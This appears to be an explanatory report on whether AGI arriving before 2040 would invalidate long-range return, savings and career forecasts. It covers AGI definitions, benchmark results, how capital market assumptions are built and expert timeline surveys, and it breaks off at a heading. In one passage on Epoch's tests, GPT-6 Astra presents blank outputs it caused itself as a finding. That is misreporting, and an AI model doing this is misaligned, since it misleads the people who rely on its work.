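# Whether Artificial General Intelligence Before 2040 Would Overturn Long-Range Investment and Career Forecasts

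## What the claim says and what the terms mean

A person who is 30 in 2026 and plans to retire at 65 will stop work in 2061. Of those 35 years of saving, 21 fall after 2040, as does the entire retirement. Planning for this requires estimates of economic growth, returns on shares and bonds, and what the person's skills will earn. Investment firms publish return forecasts for the next 10 to 15 years, statistical agencies project jobs about a decade ahead, and planners extend these figures over the remaining decades. Nearly all of this work relies on a continuity assumption, which is that growth, returns, wages and institutions will stay within the range seen in the past.

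The later years matter a great deal because returns compound. A dollar saved in 2026 that earns 5 percent a year above inflation grows to about $5.50 by 2061. If the return stays at 5 percent until 2040 and then drops to 2 percent, the same dollar grows to $3. If the return rises to 10 percent after 2040, it grows to nearly $15.

The claim is that the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) before 2040 would overturn the long-range forecasts people rely on when they save, invest and choose careers. AGI here means AI that can do almost all economically useful mental work about as well as skilled people, at no greater cost. Many AI forecasters expect AGI within the period these forecasts cover.

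### The argument in four steps

1. AGI before 2040 has a substantial probability.
2. If AGI comes, growth, interest rates, company profits and wages will leave their past range.
3. The people who make standard forecasts give this possibility little or no weight.
4. Those forecasts are therefore unreliable.

People who expect a break with the past accept all four steps. Defenders of continuity disagree about where the argument fails. Some think AGI is much further off and reject step 1. Others grant that it may come soon but reject step 2, because they expect bottlenecks to hold the economy near its old path. Bottlenecks are tasks or inputs that nobody can automate or expand quickly, and that therefore limit total output. Step 3 is a factual claim about how firms build their forecasts, and a forecaster can answer that a wide stated range already leaves room for surprises, including AI.

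Step 4 also doesn't follow from the first three steps alone, because whether a forecast is "unreliable" depends on what it is for. Suppose AGI has a 40 percent chance of arriving before 2040 and, if it does, a 50 percent chance of pushing returns outside a firm's published range, for a combined chance of 20 percent. If the firm set that range to contain the outcome 90 percent of the time, without considering AGI, the range would now contain it about 72 percent of the time (90 percent of the remaining 80 percent). This matters little to a saver who only wants a central estimate, but it is a serious problem for a pension fund that set its reserves for a 10 percent chance of a miss and now faces a chance of about 28 percent.

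### Two meanings of "overturn"

AGI could overturn a forecast in two senses, and either can happen without the other. The first is that the outcome falls outside the forecaster's stated range, as when a firm predicts that shares will return 4 to 8 percent a year and they return 15. The second is that a decision based on the forecast ought to change.

Suppose the 30-year-old's employer adds a dollar to the pension for every dollar the worker pays in. Paying in would still have been the right decision if shares returned 15 percent a year, far outside the firm's range. It would also have been right if they lost 2 percent a year for 35 years, which would leave about 99 cents for each dollar the worker contributed.

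Suppose the same person is considering a training course that costs $100,000 in fees and lost pay. An ordinary wage projection puts the extra earnings at $120,000 in today's value, $80,000 of it after 2040, so the course looks worthwhile. If there is a 30 percent chance that AGI wipes out the extra pay after 2040, the expected extra earnings fall by $24,000 to $96,000. The course is then no longer worth its cost, even though there is still a 70 percent chance that wages turn out as projected.

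We can check whether a forecast's stated range held only after the period it covers. Whether a decision should change depends on the probabilities when it is made, and this is the sense of "overturn" that matters to people who have stopped saving for retirement because they expect AGI.

### AGI and transformative AI

Definitions of AGI differ in ways that change the answer. A short history by METR, an organization that tests AI systems, goes back to a 1997 definition from the field of international security, which covered systems usable in almost any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is stricter than the definition used here in requiring systems to outperform people rather than match them, but looser in requiring it for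 "most" work rather than almost all. It also leaves out cost, which an economic forecaster cannot ignore, because a system that needs $500 of computing to replace an hour of $50 labor will not change wages much.

Other definitions are based on cognitive ability rather than the job market. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the breadth and skill of a well-educated adult, and scores systems from 0 to 100 percent using tests adapted from human psychology. A system must match that adult in every area tested, so one serious gap is enough to fail. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the systems in the 2025 study failed for this reason, and that long-term memory storage was a prominent weakness. By contrast, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, whom Musser interviewed for *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, holds that AGI arrived with the first large language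 models. Those models could barely construct an argument, but people could ask them to do almost anything, and he considers generality separate from level of ability.

Definitions of AGI vary so much that announcements of its arrival settle little. When OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era", and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, said that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test, and no generally accepted test exists. Brockman also described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept", which Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, reads as an admission that the word has become a marketing term. Reaching AGI had once been a trigger in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft.

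Transformative AI is AI that has a large and lasting effect on living standards or human survival, whether or not it counts as AGI. The phrase comes from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, whose 2016 definition requires a transition comparable to or larger than the agricultural or industrial revolution. Readers tend to underestimate how high that threshold is. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history, and the change after the industrial revolution is far larger than those around the Black Death and both world wars. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) judged that the business uses and surveillance powers of AI at the time fell far short of the threshold.

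A system can meet one of these definitions and miss another:

- AI that generates hypotheses and designs experiments could speed up science as much as the industrial revolution sped up technology, and still be unable to run a sales team. Open Philanthropy chose its wording to include such cases, which are transformative without being AGI.
- AI could do nearly all mental work at a competitive price while regulation, liability or a shortage of computer chips keeps most firms from using it. That would be AGI, and for some years it would not be transformative.
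- AI could match a well-educated adult on every psychological test and still cost more than the adult. It would pass the standard in *A Definition of AGI* and fail the one used here.

Whether steps 1 and 2 of the four-step argument hold also depends on the definition of AGI. Under Agüera y Arcas's definition, step 1 is already true, but step 2 looks false because *What to Do If You Take AGI Seriously* (2026) found no economy-wide disruption of the US labor market more than three years after the release of ChatGPT. Defining AGI as something that replaces most mental labor across the economy makes step 2 far more plausible but step 1 harder to establish. The same essay distinguishes four milestones that are often called AGI: competence at remote office work, the ability to run long tasks with little oversight, faster AI research, and the replacement of most mental labor at acceptable cost and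 risk. An argument cannot establish its conclusion if it takes its date from forecasts of the easiest milestone and its economic effects from the hardest.

The term is still useful. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers cannot say at which step they entered it, but they were right to plan for it from below. Ord thinks the point that matters for planning is when AI brings civilization-wide changes, such as making half of all people permanently unemployable or doubling the global rate of technological progress.

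### What AI systems can do in December 2026

The best systems now do very well on problems whose answers can be checked. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on the top tier of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Within days of Astra's release, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, as relayed by the AGI Society, a stronger internal model generated the proposed proof, and Astra then helped formalize and verify it.

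Systems can also work alone for longer. METR measures this by how long a human expert would need for tasks that the system completes about half the time. In March 2026, Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the figure was about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with about five hours for a model released two and a half months earlier. The margin of error on the 12-hour estimate ran from 5 to 66 hours because the test had few tasks hard enough to tell strong models apart. Newer models have exceeded that estimate, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

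AI agents still fail at whole jobs more often than they succeed. The Remote Labor Index measures how often their work on real paid freelance projects is at least as good as a professional's. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page reports a score of 41.3 percent for that model, 17.9 percent for its predecessor and 20.8 percent for GPT-6 Astra. The best agent scored 2.5 percent when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, so the top score has risen more than sixteenfold in about a year.

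The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's tasks, and the failures were more informative than the scores. In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two leading models met 65 percent of the criteria an employee's work would have to meet. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22 percent of the runs returned nothing. It then presented the blanks as a discovery about those models. A manager would have sent back every one of these pieces of work. However, Epoch had already dropped one task from the test, making a basic chart, because a model could do it acceptably most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates it. Newer models also fell short. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models in November, and none met the employee standard.

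In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) defines AGI more narrowly than most, covering only intellectual tasks done on a computer, and calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI. The model mostly lacked taste and the ability to notice when its own work was dull or misjudged. METR (2026) tested the related Claude Mythos 5.2 before release and thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that the model could fully automate AI research and development. AGI has not arrived by the definition used here, but a 35-year plan based on AI's current failures assumes that they will last.

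### Probabilities by date, and what a forecast is conditional on

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. A single year is ambiguous, because "2032" could mean the most likely year or the year by which the probability reaches 50 percent, and the two can be far apart. Forecasters can avoid this confusion by giving probabilities for specific dates, such as 10 percent by 2030 and 40 percent by the end of 2040.

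The effects of AGI need a conditional forecast, which gives what happens if a stated event occurs. An unconditional forecast averages all the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. Suppose the economy would grow 8 percent a year with AGI and 2 percent without it, and AGI has a 40 percent chance. The unconditional average is 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 2 = 4.4 percent, although growth would not be 4.4 percent in either case. The most likely outcome is 2 percent, which is far below the average, so a reader cannot judge a published forecast of 2 percent without knowing which of the two it was meant to estimate.

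Some apparent disagreements come from mixing the two kinds of forecast. *What to Do If You Take AGI Seriously* cites a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would add a total of 0.66 percent to productivity over the next ten years. Forecasts of explosive growth, often taken as 30 percent a year or more, are far higher, but they usually describe what would follow if AGI arrived. Both could be right if AGI takes longer than ten years.

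To compare a probability by 2040 with a plan that ends in some other year, it helps to convert it into a yearly chance. If AGI has probability *P* of arriving within *n* years, and the chance is the same in every year that it has not yet arrived, the yearly chance is

1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*n*).

There are 14 years from the end of 2026 to the end of 2040. If *P* is 40 percent, the chance of no AGI in that time is 0.6. The fourteenth root of 0.6 is about 0.964, so the yearly chance of AGI, assumed constant, is about 3.6 percent. (Dividing 40 by 14 gives 2.9, which is too low because each year's chance applies only if AGI has not already arrived.) The same rate gives the chance of AGI by other dates, such as the end of a ten-year return forecast in 2036 or the retirement in 2061.

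| Chance of AGI by end of 2040 | Constant yearly chance | Chance by end of 2036 | Chance by end of 2061 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.7–0.8% | 7% | 23% |
| 20% | 1.6% | 15% | 43% |
| 40% | 3.6% | 31% | 72% |
| 60% | 6.3% | 48% | 90% |

Even a 10 percent chance of AGI before 2040 implies a nearly 25 percent chance before the 30-year-old retires, if the yearly chance stays constant.

The constant rate is a simplification, and forecasters rarely assume one. Ord's own forecast for Forethought, which concerns transformative AI rather than AGI, gives a 10 percent chance within 3 years, an even chance by 2038, and a 10 percent chance of taking more than 100 years. This works out to a yearly chance of about 3.5 percent for the first 3 years, a little over 6 percent from then until 2038, and less than 2 percent on average after that. On such a forecast, a decade without transformative AI would be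 a reason to lower the yearly chance for the decades that follow, and the last column of the table would overstate what a saver should expect by 2061.

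## How long-range investment forecasts are made

Investment firms publish 10- to 15-year forecasts called capital market assumptions, which estimate the return and risk of each class of assets, such as shares in large US companies or government bonds. Pension funds and advisers use them to decide how much of each asset to hold and how much a household has to save. According to CFA Institute's *The “Relatively” Easy Way to Forecast Long-Term Returns* (2015), randomness dominates short-term returns, but a forecaster can work out part of a ten-year return by arithmetic.

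### Shares

A shareholder earns dividends plus any rise in the share's price. The price is the company's profit per share multiplied by the price-earnings ratio, which is what investors pay for one dollar of yearly profit. Eaton Vance, an asset manager, splits shareholder returns along these lines, and the result is the building-block method:

yearly return ≈ dividend yield + growth in profit per share + change in the price-earnings ratio

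For any past period this is true by definition, apart from rounding. It becomes a forecast when someone fills in future values.

Forecasters take the dividend yield directly from today's market. To estimate profit growth, they start with economic growth, add inflation, and adjust for companies whose sales grow faster or slower than the economy. They then allow for changes in profit margins and in the number of shares, since buybacks spread a company's profit over fewer shares. The last component, the change in the price-earnings ratio, depends on where the forecaster thinks the ratio will settle. A fall from 25 to 20 over ten years would take about 2.2 percentage points a year off the return.

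J.P. Morgan Private Bank's *30 years of foresight* gives most of the components of the firm's 2026 forecast that large US stocks will return 6.7 percent a year. The last component in the table is the total minus the others.

| Block | Points a year | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue growth | +6.0 | Forecast US growth of 4.3% including inflation, plus 1.7 for fast-growing sectors and foreign sales |
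| Share buybacks | +3.0 | Assumption about company behavior |
| New shares issued | −1.5 | Assumption about company behavior |
| Dividends | +1.7 | Today's yield, with a later rise |
| Valuation and profit margins | −2.5 | Assumed gradual fall in price-earnings ratios, and any change in margins |
| Total | 6.7 | |

Only today's dividend yield and price-earnings ratio are observations. The other inputs depend to some degree on the past. J.P. Morgan Private Bank justifies its assumption that company revenue will grow faster than the economy by noting that it has done so more than 60 percent of the time. Over 12 years, the assumed gap in growth would make company revenues about a fifth larger relative to the US economy.

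Economic growth is the input that AGI would affect most directly. Official US baselines put long-run growth after inflation at about 1.7 to 2.0 percent a year. They mainly combine growth in hours worked with growth in output per hour. The size of the workforce in ten years is fairly predictable because most of the workers are already alive. Output per hour is harder to predict, and forecasters mostly extend its past trend. J.P. Morgan's 2026 figure of 1.8 percent was within the official range. Capital Group, which forecasts 20 years ahead, kept its 2026 growth assumptions close to the previous year's and below the growth of earlier decades, even though it thinks AI could become a powerful source of productivity.

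### Bonds

A bond promises fixed payments, so the best guide to its return is its yield on the day of purchase. Someone who buys a ten-year government bond yielding 5 percent and holds it to maturity will earn about 5 percent a year, as long as the government pays and they can reinvest the interest at similar yields.

Bond funds are slightly more complicated because they keep replacing old bonds with new ones. Suppose a fund yields 5 percent and loses about 6 percent of its value for each one-point rise in yields. If yields jump to 7 percent the day after purchase, the fund loses about 12 percent at once but then earns 7 percent a year. In just under seven years it catches up with what it would have earned at 5 percent, and over ten years it returns about 5.6 percent a year. If the same jump comes at the end of the ninth year, the fund has little time to recover and returns only about 3.9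 percent a year over the ten years. A sudden change in interest rates therefore does the most damage to a bond forecast when it comes late in the period. The investor is also still exposed to inflation, which reduces what the fixed payments will buy.

Starting yields explain most of the recent rise in bond forecasts. In 2021, J.P. Morgan Asset Management expected global bonds to return 2.1 percent a year. It now expects 5.3 percent, its highest figure in two decades. The firm also must assume where yields will settle, and it has raised its estimate of how far long-term yields will exceed short-term ones.

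### How much AI is in J.P. Morgan's forecast

J.P. Morgan Asset Management released its 2027 assumptions, which cover the next 10 to 15 years, in October 2026. It raised its forecast of annual returns from 6.7 to 7.5 percent for shares in large US companies, and from 6.4 to 7.0 percent for a portfolio of 60 percent global shares and 40 percent US bonds. These figures are not adjusted for inflation.

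AI is a large part of the reason for J.P. Morgan's higher share forecast. The firm expects a $15 trillion investment boom, centered on AI and lasting until 2040. It expects the boom to raise the growth of total factor productivity (the part of output growth that more labor and equipment do not explain) by half, from an implied rate of about 0.8 percentage points a year to 1.2. Its forecast for US growth after inflation rises from 1.8 to 2.1 percent, slightly above the official range. The firm attributes the higher share forecast to profit margins of more than 15 percent, so AI affects the forecast through profits as well as growth.

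J.P. Morgan's assumption of an extra 0.4 points of productivity growth a year for 14 years would make the economy about 6 percent larger in 2040 than otherwise. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models three paths for the US economy up to 2030. The modest path adds less than half a point to growth by 2030, which is close to J.P. Morgan's assumption. In the extreme path, the economy grows 15 percent a year by 2030. A single year at that rate would add more than twice as much extra output as J.P. Morgan's assumption adds in 14 years.

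J.P. Morgan forecasts successful AI without AGI. It expects AI use to spread from 6 percent of US work hours today to 40 percent of today's tasks by 2040. It expects the gains to come gradually, mostly in the 2030s and later, and thinks this steady pace should limit rapid job losses across the economy. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme path, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. The two forecasts differ more than a comparison of AI use alone would show, because J.P. Morgan's starting figure counts hours in which AI assists a worker, while the extreme path has AI doing the work itself.

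A forecast's inputs matter more than its method. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares two 2024 papers, one by Daron Acemoglu and one by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel. Both papers use the same formula for AI's effect on productivity, but with different inputs, and they reach very different conclusions.

The 7.5 percent forecast is also conditional. J.P. Morgan Private Bank explains in its notes to the 2026 edition that each expected return depends on an economic scenario, and that actual returns could differ even if the scenario comes true. The figure is therefore not an average over worlds with and without AGI. The scenario assumes that owners of capital will keep gaining faster than workers, and the firm considers misjudging that balance the greatest risk to its outlook. It also sees a chance that AI will raise profits more than the firm expects,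 and it has raised its estimates of how much share prices will fluctuate.

### Whether Vanguard's range could contain AGI

The fund company Vanguard uses a statistical model that estimates how economic conditions and asset returns have moved together in monthly data going back as far as 1960. The model then generates 10,000 possible futures for each type of asset, with random shocks included. In October, Vanguard (2026) forecast that over ten years US shares would return 4.8 to 6.8 percent a year and US bonds 5.1 to 6.1 percent, before inflation.

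These published ranges are much narrower than the model's full results. Every share range is two percentage points wide and every bond range one point, whatever the market, because each is a band around the middle outcome. A 9 percent return on US shares would fall outside the published range but would not be unusual in the model's results.

A rough calculation shows how much wider the full range of simulated outcomes might be. If the median outcome for US shares is 5.8 percent a year, the standard deviation of yearly returns is 17 percent, and each year is independent of the last, about 600 of 10,000 simulated decades would average 15 percent a year or more. About 13 would lose at least 10 percent a year, and fewer than one would average 30 percent or more. Vanguard's model allows for more extreme outcomes, so its counts would differ.

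The full range could therefore include the share returns of a moderate AGI boom. But a simulated decade of 15 percent returns results from ordinary causes, such as rising profits and valuations, and its interest rates and inflation follow the patterns of past decades. AGI might break those patterns, and the 600 lucky decades don't measure how likely that is. An earlier Vanguard paper noted that simulation can produce extremes missing from the historical sample, but that the resulting estimates of risk depend on the assumed distributions. Vanguard now warns that its model "may be underestimating extreme negative scenarios" that did not occur in the historical data.

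Vanguard considers AI outside the model. In *Market perspectives* (2026), it expects US growth of about 3 percent in 2027 and an uneven shift from building AI to using it widely. It advises investors to hold portfolios that do not depend on getting the timing right, which they can do without deciding how likely AGI is.

### From a return to a savings rate

Financial plans last much longer than the forecasts they use. If the 30-year-old who retires in 2061 lives to 95, the age ThinkAdvisor (2021) uses in a similar example, the plan covers 65 years and ends in 2091. J.P. Morgan's forecast reaches 2041 at the latest, so the plan needs some other assumption for at least 50 of those years.

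Suppose this person earns $60,000 a year and wants $30,000 a year from savings during 30 years of retirement, all in today's money. If savings earn *r* a year above inflation throughout, the amount to save each year is

$30,000 × (1 − (1 + *r*)^−30) / ((1 + *r*)^35 − 1).

Subtracting 2.5 percent inflation from J.P. Morgan's 7.0 percent return forecast gives *r* = 4.5 percent. At that rate, the worker has to save about $6,000 a year, or 10 percent of pay. The midpoints of Vanguard's ranges give about 5.7 percent for a similar mix of US shares and bonds, or 3.2 percent after inflation. This lower return raises the required saving to about $9,100 a year, or 15 percent of pay.

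The standard figures are imprecise even without AGI. Two respected firms, neither of which includes AGI in its central forecast, disagree by enough to raise this person's savings rate by half. By comparison, if J.P. Morgan's 0.3-point upgrade to US growth passed fully into returns, it would lower the savings rate by only about one point of pay.

### How much of a share's value comes after 2040

Share prices already include a view of the years after 2040, because a share is worth the value today of all its future dividends. Suppose the next dividend is *D*, dividends grow at a yearly rate *g*, and investors discount future income at a yearly rate *r*. The value today is

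*D*/(1 + *r*) + *D*(1 + *g*)/(1 + *r*)² + *D*(1 + *g*)²/(1 + *r*)³ + …

Each term is the previous one multiplied by (1 + *g*)/(1 + *r*). If *r* is greater than *g*, the terms shrink and the sum is

price = *D* / (*r* − *g*).

With a discount rate of 7 percent and growth of 4.5 percent, the price is 1/0.025, or 40 times the next dividend. Rearranging the formula gives *r* = *D*/price + *g*, or 2.5 + 4.5 = 7 percent, which is the building-block method with no change in valuation.

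If a stock's dividends grow at a yearly rate *g* and are discounted at a yearly rate *r*, the fraction of its value that comes from dividends paid more than *n* years from now is ((1 + *g*)/(1 + *r*))^*n*. With growth of 4.5 percent and a discount rate of 7 percent, the fraction of its value at the end of 2026 that comes from dividends paid after 2040, 14 years later, is (1.045/1.07)^14, or about 72 percent. About half comes from dividends paid after 2055.

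The price is very sensitive to those distant years:

- If shareholders receive nothing after 2040, the share is worth about 11 times the next dividend rather than 40.
- If dividends grow 15 percent a year from 2041 to 2050 and then return to 4.5 percent, it is worth about 81 times the next dividend.
- If growth and the discount rate both rise by one point for good, the price does not change, because the formula depends only on the gap between them.

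A forecaster cannot simply put explosive growth into this formula, because the sum is infinite if growth stays at or above the discount rate forever. Analysts forecast some years individually and make a simpler assumption about the rest. Morgan Stanley (2026) describes one such method, in which a company's results fade toward the average over time. This fade describes most companies' past results reasonably well, and analysts who use it assume that the pattern will continue in the years that account for most of the price.

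### How well past forecasts did

Ten-year forecasts have been reasonably accurate for mixed portfolios but less so for individual markets. *Tuning in to reasonable expectations* (Davis, 2021) compared Vanguard's earlier forecasts with actual returns. Returns on a portfolio of 60 percent shares and 40 percent bonds mostly fell within the expected range. US shares did better than expected and shares elsewhere did worse, so the portfolio forecast was accurate partly because these two errors offset each other. Davis, Vanguard's chief economist, attributed much of the US error to valuation, the hardest of the three blocks to forecast, because investors paid more for each dollar of profit.

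Vanguard's range in that comparison ran from the 25th to the 75th percentile of its simulations, so if the forecast was well calibrated, actual returns should fall outside the range about half the time. They fell inside it most of the time, which may mean that the range was somewhat wide for a mixed portfolio, or that returns in that period happened to be easy to predict.

Other firms also report good results. Callan, an investment consultant, has compared its ten-year forecasts since 1989 with what a mixed portfolio earned, and says it has done "not too badly". Research Affiliates (2025) found that average returns over five and ten years broadly matched its expectations. The main exception was the roughly 2 percent of cases in which it expected losses of up to 2 percent a year, when actual returns tended to be worse than expected.

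Most assessments of these forecasts come from the firms that made them, but some outsiders are fairly positive too. Advisor Perspectives' *Examining Vanguard’s Forecasted Returns for the Decade Ahead* (2025) calls most market forecasts "worse than worthless" but makes an exception for Vanguard's, which give probabilities over ten years. Dimensional's *Reality Check*, which compares ten firms' forecasts for 2014 to 2023 with actual returns, is more cautious and warns that even well-made forecasts can hurt investors if misused.

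Callan's 37 years of forecasts also provide few separate tests of accuracy. Ten-year periods that start one year apart share nine of their ten years, and the record contains fewer than four decades that don't overlap. The forecasts held up through the 2008 financial crisis and a pandemic, but they have not been tested against a lasting change in how the economy grows.

### Why forecasters assume continuity

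Past growth is the strongest argument for continuity. US output per person has grown by roughly 2 percent a year for well over a century. Electricity, cars and computers did not break that trend, and AI has not done so yet. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), Carollo, Crane and other Federal Reserve economists found that AI's effect on overall productivity growth appears small so far, and that the recent improvement probably has older causes. They did most of the analysis in June 2026. In April 2026, Merrill's *Capital Market Outlook* forecast gradual gains from AI, without extreme job losses or permanently higher interest rates, because firms take time to adopt it and demand limits how much they can sell.

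Such evidence is a good reason to doubt that AGI has already changed the economy. It is less useful for predicting what AGI would do after arriving, since AI that cannot yet do most jobs is unlikely to replace most workers.

A second difficulty is the lack of data. Statistical models are fitted to examples, and there are none of an economy with AGI. The investment strategist Jim Masturzo argues that even the financial record is too short for historical averages to mean much, and he criticizes asset owners who treat the past as a reasonable guide to the future. Any probability of AGI in a forecast would have to come from judgment, which clients can easily dispute. But leaving AGI out is also a judgment, because it amounts to giving AGI a probability of zero.

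Professional duty also encourages the use of standard assumptions. US pension law requires the people who run private pension funds to act as a prudent expert would. A trustee who follows standard assumptions has a ready defense if those assumptions prove wrong, while one who cut contributions in 2026 because AGI might make everyone rich would have to defend that choice personally. Being wrong alone is also worse for an investor than being wrong with everyone else, as John Maynard Keynes observed in the 1930s. Clients judge investment managers over periods much shorter than ten years, so a manager who correctly expects a break from past trends in 2038 could lose every client by 2031.

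Duty and reputation explain why firms publish similar forecasts, but they are not evidence that the forecasts are right. If ten firms each assume continuity because the others do, their agreement should count for much less than ten independent opinions.

Failed predictions of a break with the past are better evidence. In 1979 *BusinessWeek* announced "The Death of Equities", three years before one of the longest rises in US share prices began. In 1999 James Glassman and Kevin Hassett predicted in *Dow 36,000* that the Dow Jones index, then around 10,000, could more than triple within a few years. They argued that investors should accept a lower discount rate on shares. In the dividend formula, a lower rate narrows the gap between *r* and *g*, which greatly raises the price. The index first reached 36,000 in 2021.

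In 1965 the computer scientist Herbert Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Forecasters who ignored him were right to do so, and his failed prediction is a reason to be careful with similar ones now, though a weaker reason than it was ten years ago. Simon was extrapolating from programs that could prove theorems in elementary logic, whereas the best AI agents now match or beat professionals on about two in five of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

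## Expert forecasts of when AGI will arrive

Forecasters who follow AI closely disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, and in November 2026 several of the best known moved their dates much earlier. The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, the research group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028, if nobody deliberately slows development by much.

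The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, as Nextgov/FCW reported in *"I was seriously wrong"* (2026). The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had thought superintelligence was most of a decade away, but in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) he expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. The researcher Ege Erdil, long known for later dates, remains more cautious. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a debate published by Patel, Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, in which AI speeds up its own development until it surpasses every human expert. His median estimate for full automation was 2040.

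Three larger groups are also worth comparing:

- About 1,900 people have answered Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a question on a public forecasting website.
- The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly polls AI scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers, along with "superforecasters", who have very accurate records on geopolitical questions. Its latest AGI forecasts are in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).
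- A 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues is the subject of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

| Who | Date | What they forecast | Forecast | Chance before 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Nov 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks, without a deliberate slowdown | 35–65% before 2028 | At least 35–65% |
| Sentinel | Nov 2026 | Superhuman AI | About 2028 | Above 50%, if 2028 is a median |
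| Patel | Nov 2026 | AI that matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 | Above 50%, if "expects" means more likely than not |
| Metaculus | Dec 2026 | A general AI system that meets four conditions | Median April 2030 | Probably 75% or more |
| Ord, for Forethought | 2026 | Transformative AI | Median 2038 | About 52% |
| Erdil | Nov 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 | About 50% |
| Panel superforecasters | Apr–May 2026 | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 | Below 40% |
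| Panel experts | Apr–May 2026 | Same | 80% before 2100; if so, 25% by 2039 and median 2050 | About 20% |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 | Roughly 35–40% |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Machines could fully automate every occupation | 10% by 2037, 50% by 2116 | Just over 10% |

The last column is partly calculated. The figure for the panel's experts is 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20, which is approximate because 0.8 and 0.25 are both medians across respondents. The Metaculus figure is based on the assumption that today's forecasts are spread about as widely as they were in February 2025, when the median was also April 2030 and a quarter of the probability fell after April 2038.

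The panel's median date of 2050 applies only if AGI arrives before 2100, a condition that Lee (2026) omits in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*. The panel's chance of AGI before 2100 is 80 percent, so the overall chance reaches 50 percent when the conditional chance reaches 62.5 percent (0.5/0.8), around 2057. By 2061, when the 30-year-old saver retires, the experts' figures imply an overall chance of about 55 percent. That is higher than the 43 percent that a constant yearly chance would give, because these experts think AGI is more likely in the 2040s and 2050s than in the next decade.

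Serious forecasters who put AGI after 2040 are therefore not hard to find, and the panel's median expert is one of them. But the panel's forecasts, which use a definition fairly close to the one used here, still imply a one-in-five chance of AGI before 2040. The experts answered before the evidence appeared that led several forecasters to revise their dates in November.

### How definitions and wording change the answer

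The last two rows of the table come from the same survey, but researchers' median forecasts were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, a gap of 69 years. An occupation is mostly a set of tasks, so machines that outperform people at every task should be able to do every occupation. Respondents were supposed to ignore whether firms would adopt the machines, so slow adoption shouldn't explain the gap. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, treats the gap as a framing effect, in which a question's wording changes the answer. If so, neither date can be read as a settled belief.

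AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines the answers to the two questions and recommends giving two dates instead of one median. By that method, researchers put a 20 percent chance on full automation becoming feasible by 2048 and an 80 percent chance on it by 2103. This is a fairer summary than "2047", although it averages answers that are inconsistent for reasons nobody has explained.

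Metaculus forecasters are using yet another definition of AGI, which 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* notes has four conditions. One requires enough robotic skill to assemble a complicated model car, which AGI as defined here would not need, but the definition sets no limit on the system's running cost. Anthony (2020) opened a companion question about "weakly general" AI, which has easier conditions. In October 2025 the median forecast was August 2027 for the weak version and October 2033, six years later, for the stronger one.

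Under the panel's definition, AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and it can cost up to five times as much as the person. This skill requirement is stricter than the one used in this report, but the cost limit is looser. Panelists are asked when most of them will *agree* that AGI exists, so a panelist who expects AGI in 2036 followed by three years of argument should answer 2039.

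This kind of wording has already caused one error. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that experts gave a 23 percent chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. It had asked panelists to predict what share of the panel would choose the rapid scenario as the best match for reality. The answer is a predicted vote share, which can't be converted into a probability for use in a financial plan without more information. If a pollster expects a party to win 45 percent of the vote, its chance of coming first could be 5 percent or 95 percent, depending on the other parties. After readers pointed this out, the institute corrected the report to say that the average expert expected 23 percent of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

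On average, the panel's experts also gave a 35 percent chance that by 2040 AI will matter at least as much as a "technology of the millennium", such as agriculture. That is well above the 20 percent implied for AGI, so some experts must expect AI to transform society before it meets the panel's test for AGI.

### How forecasters arrive at a date

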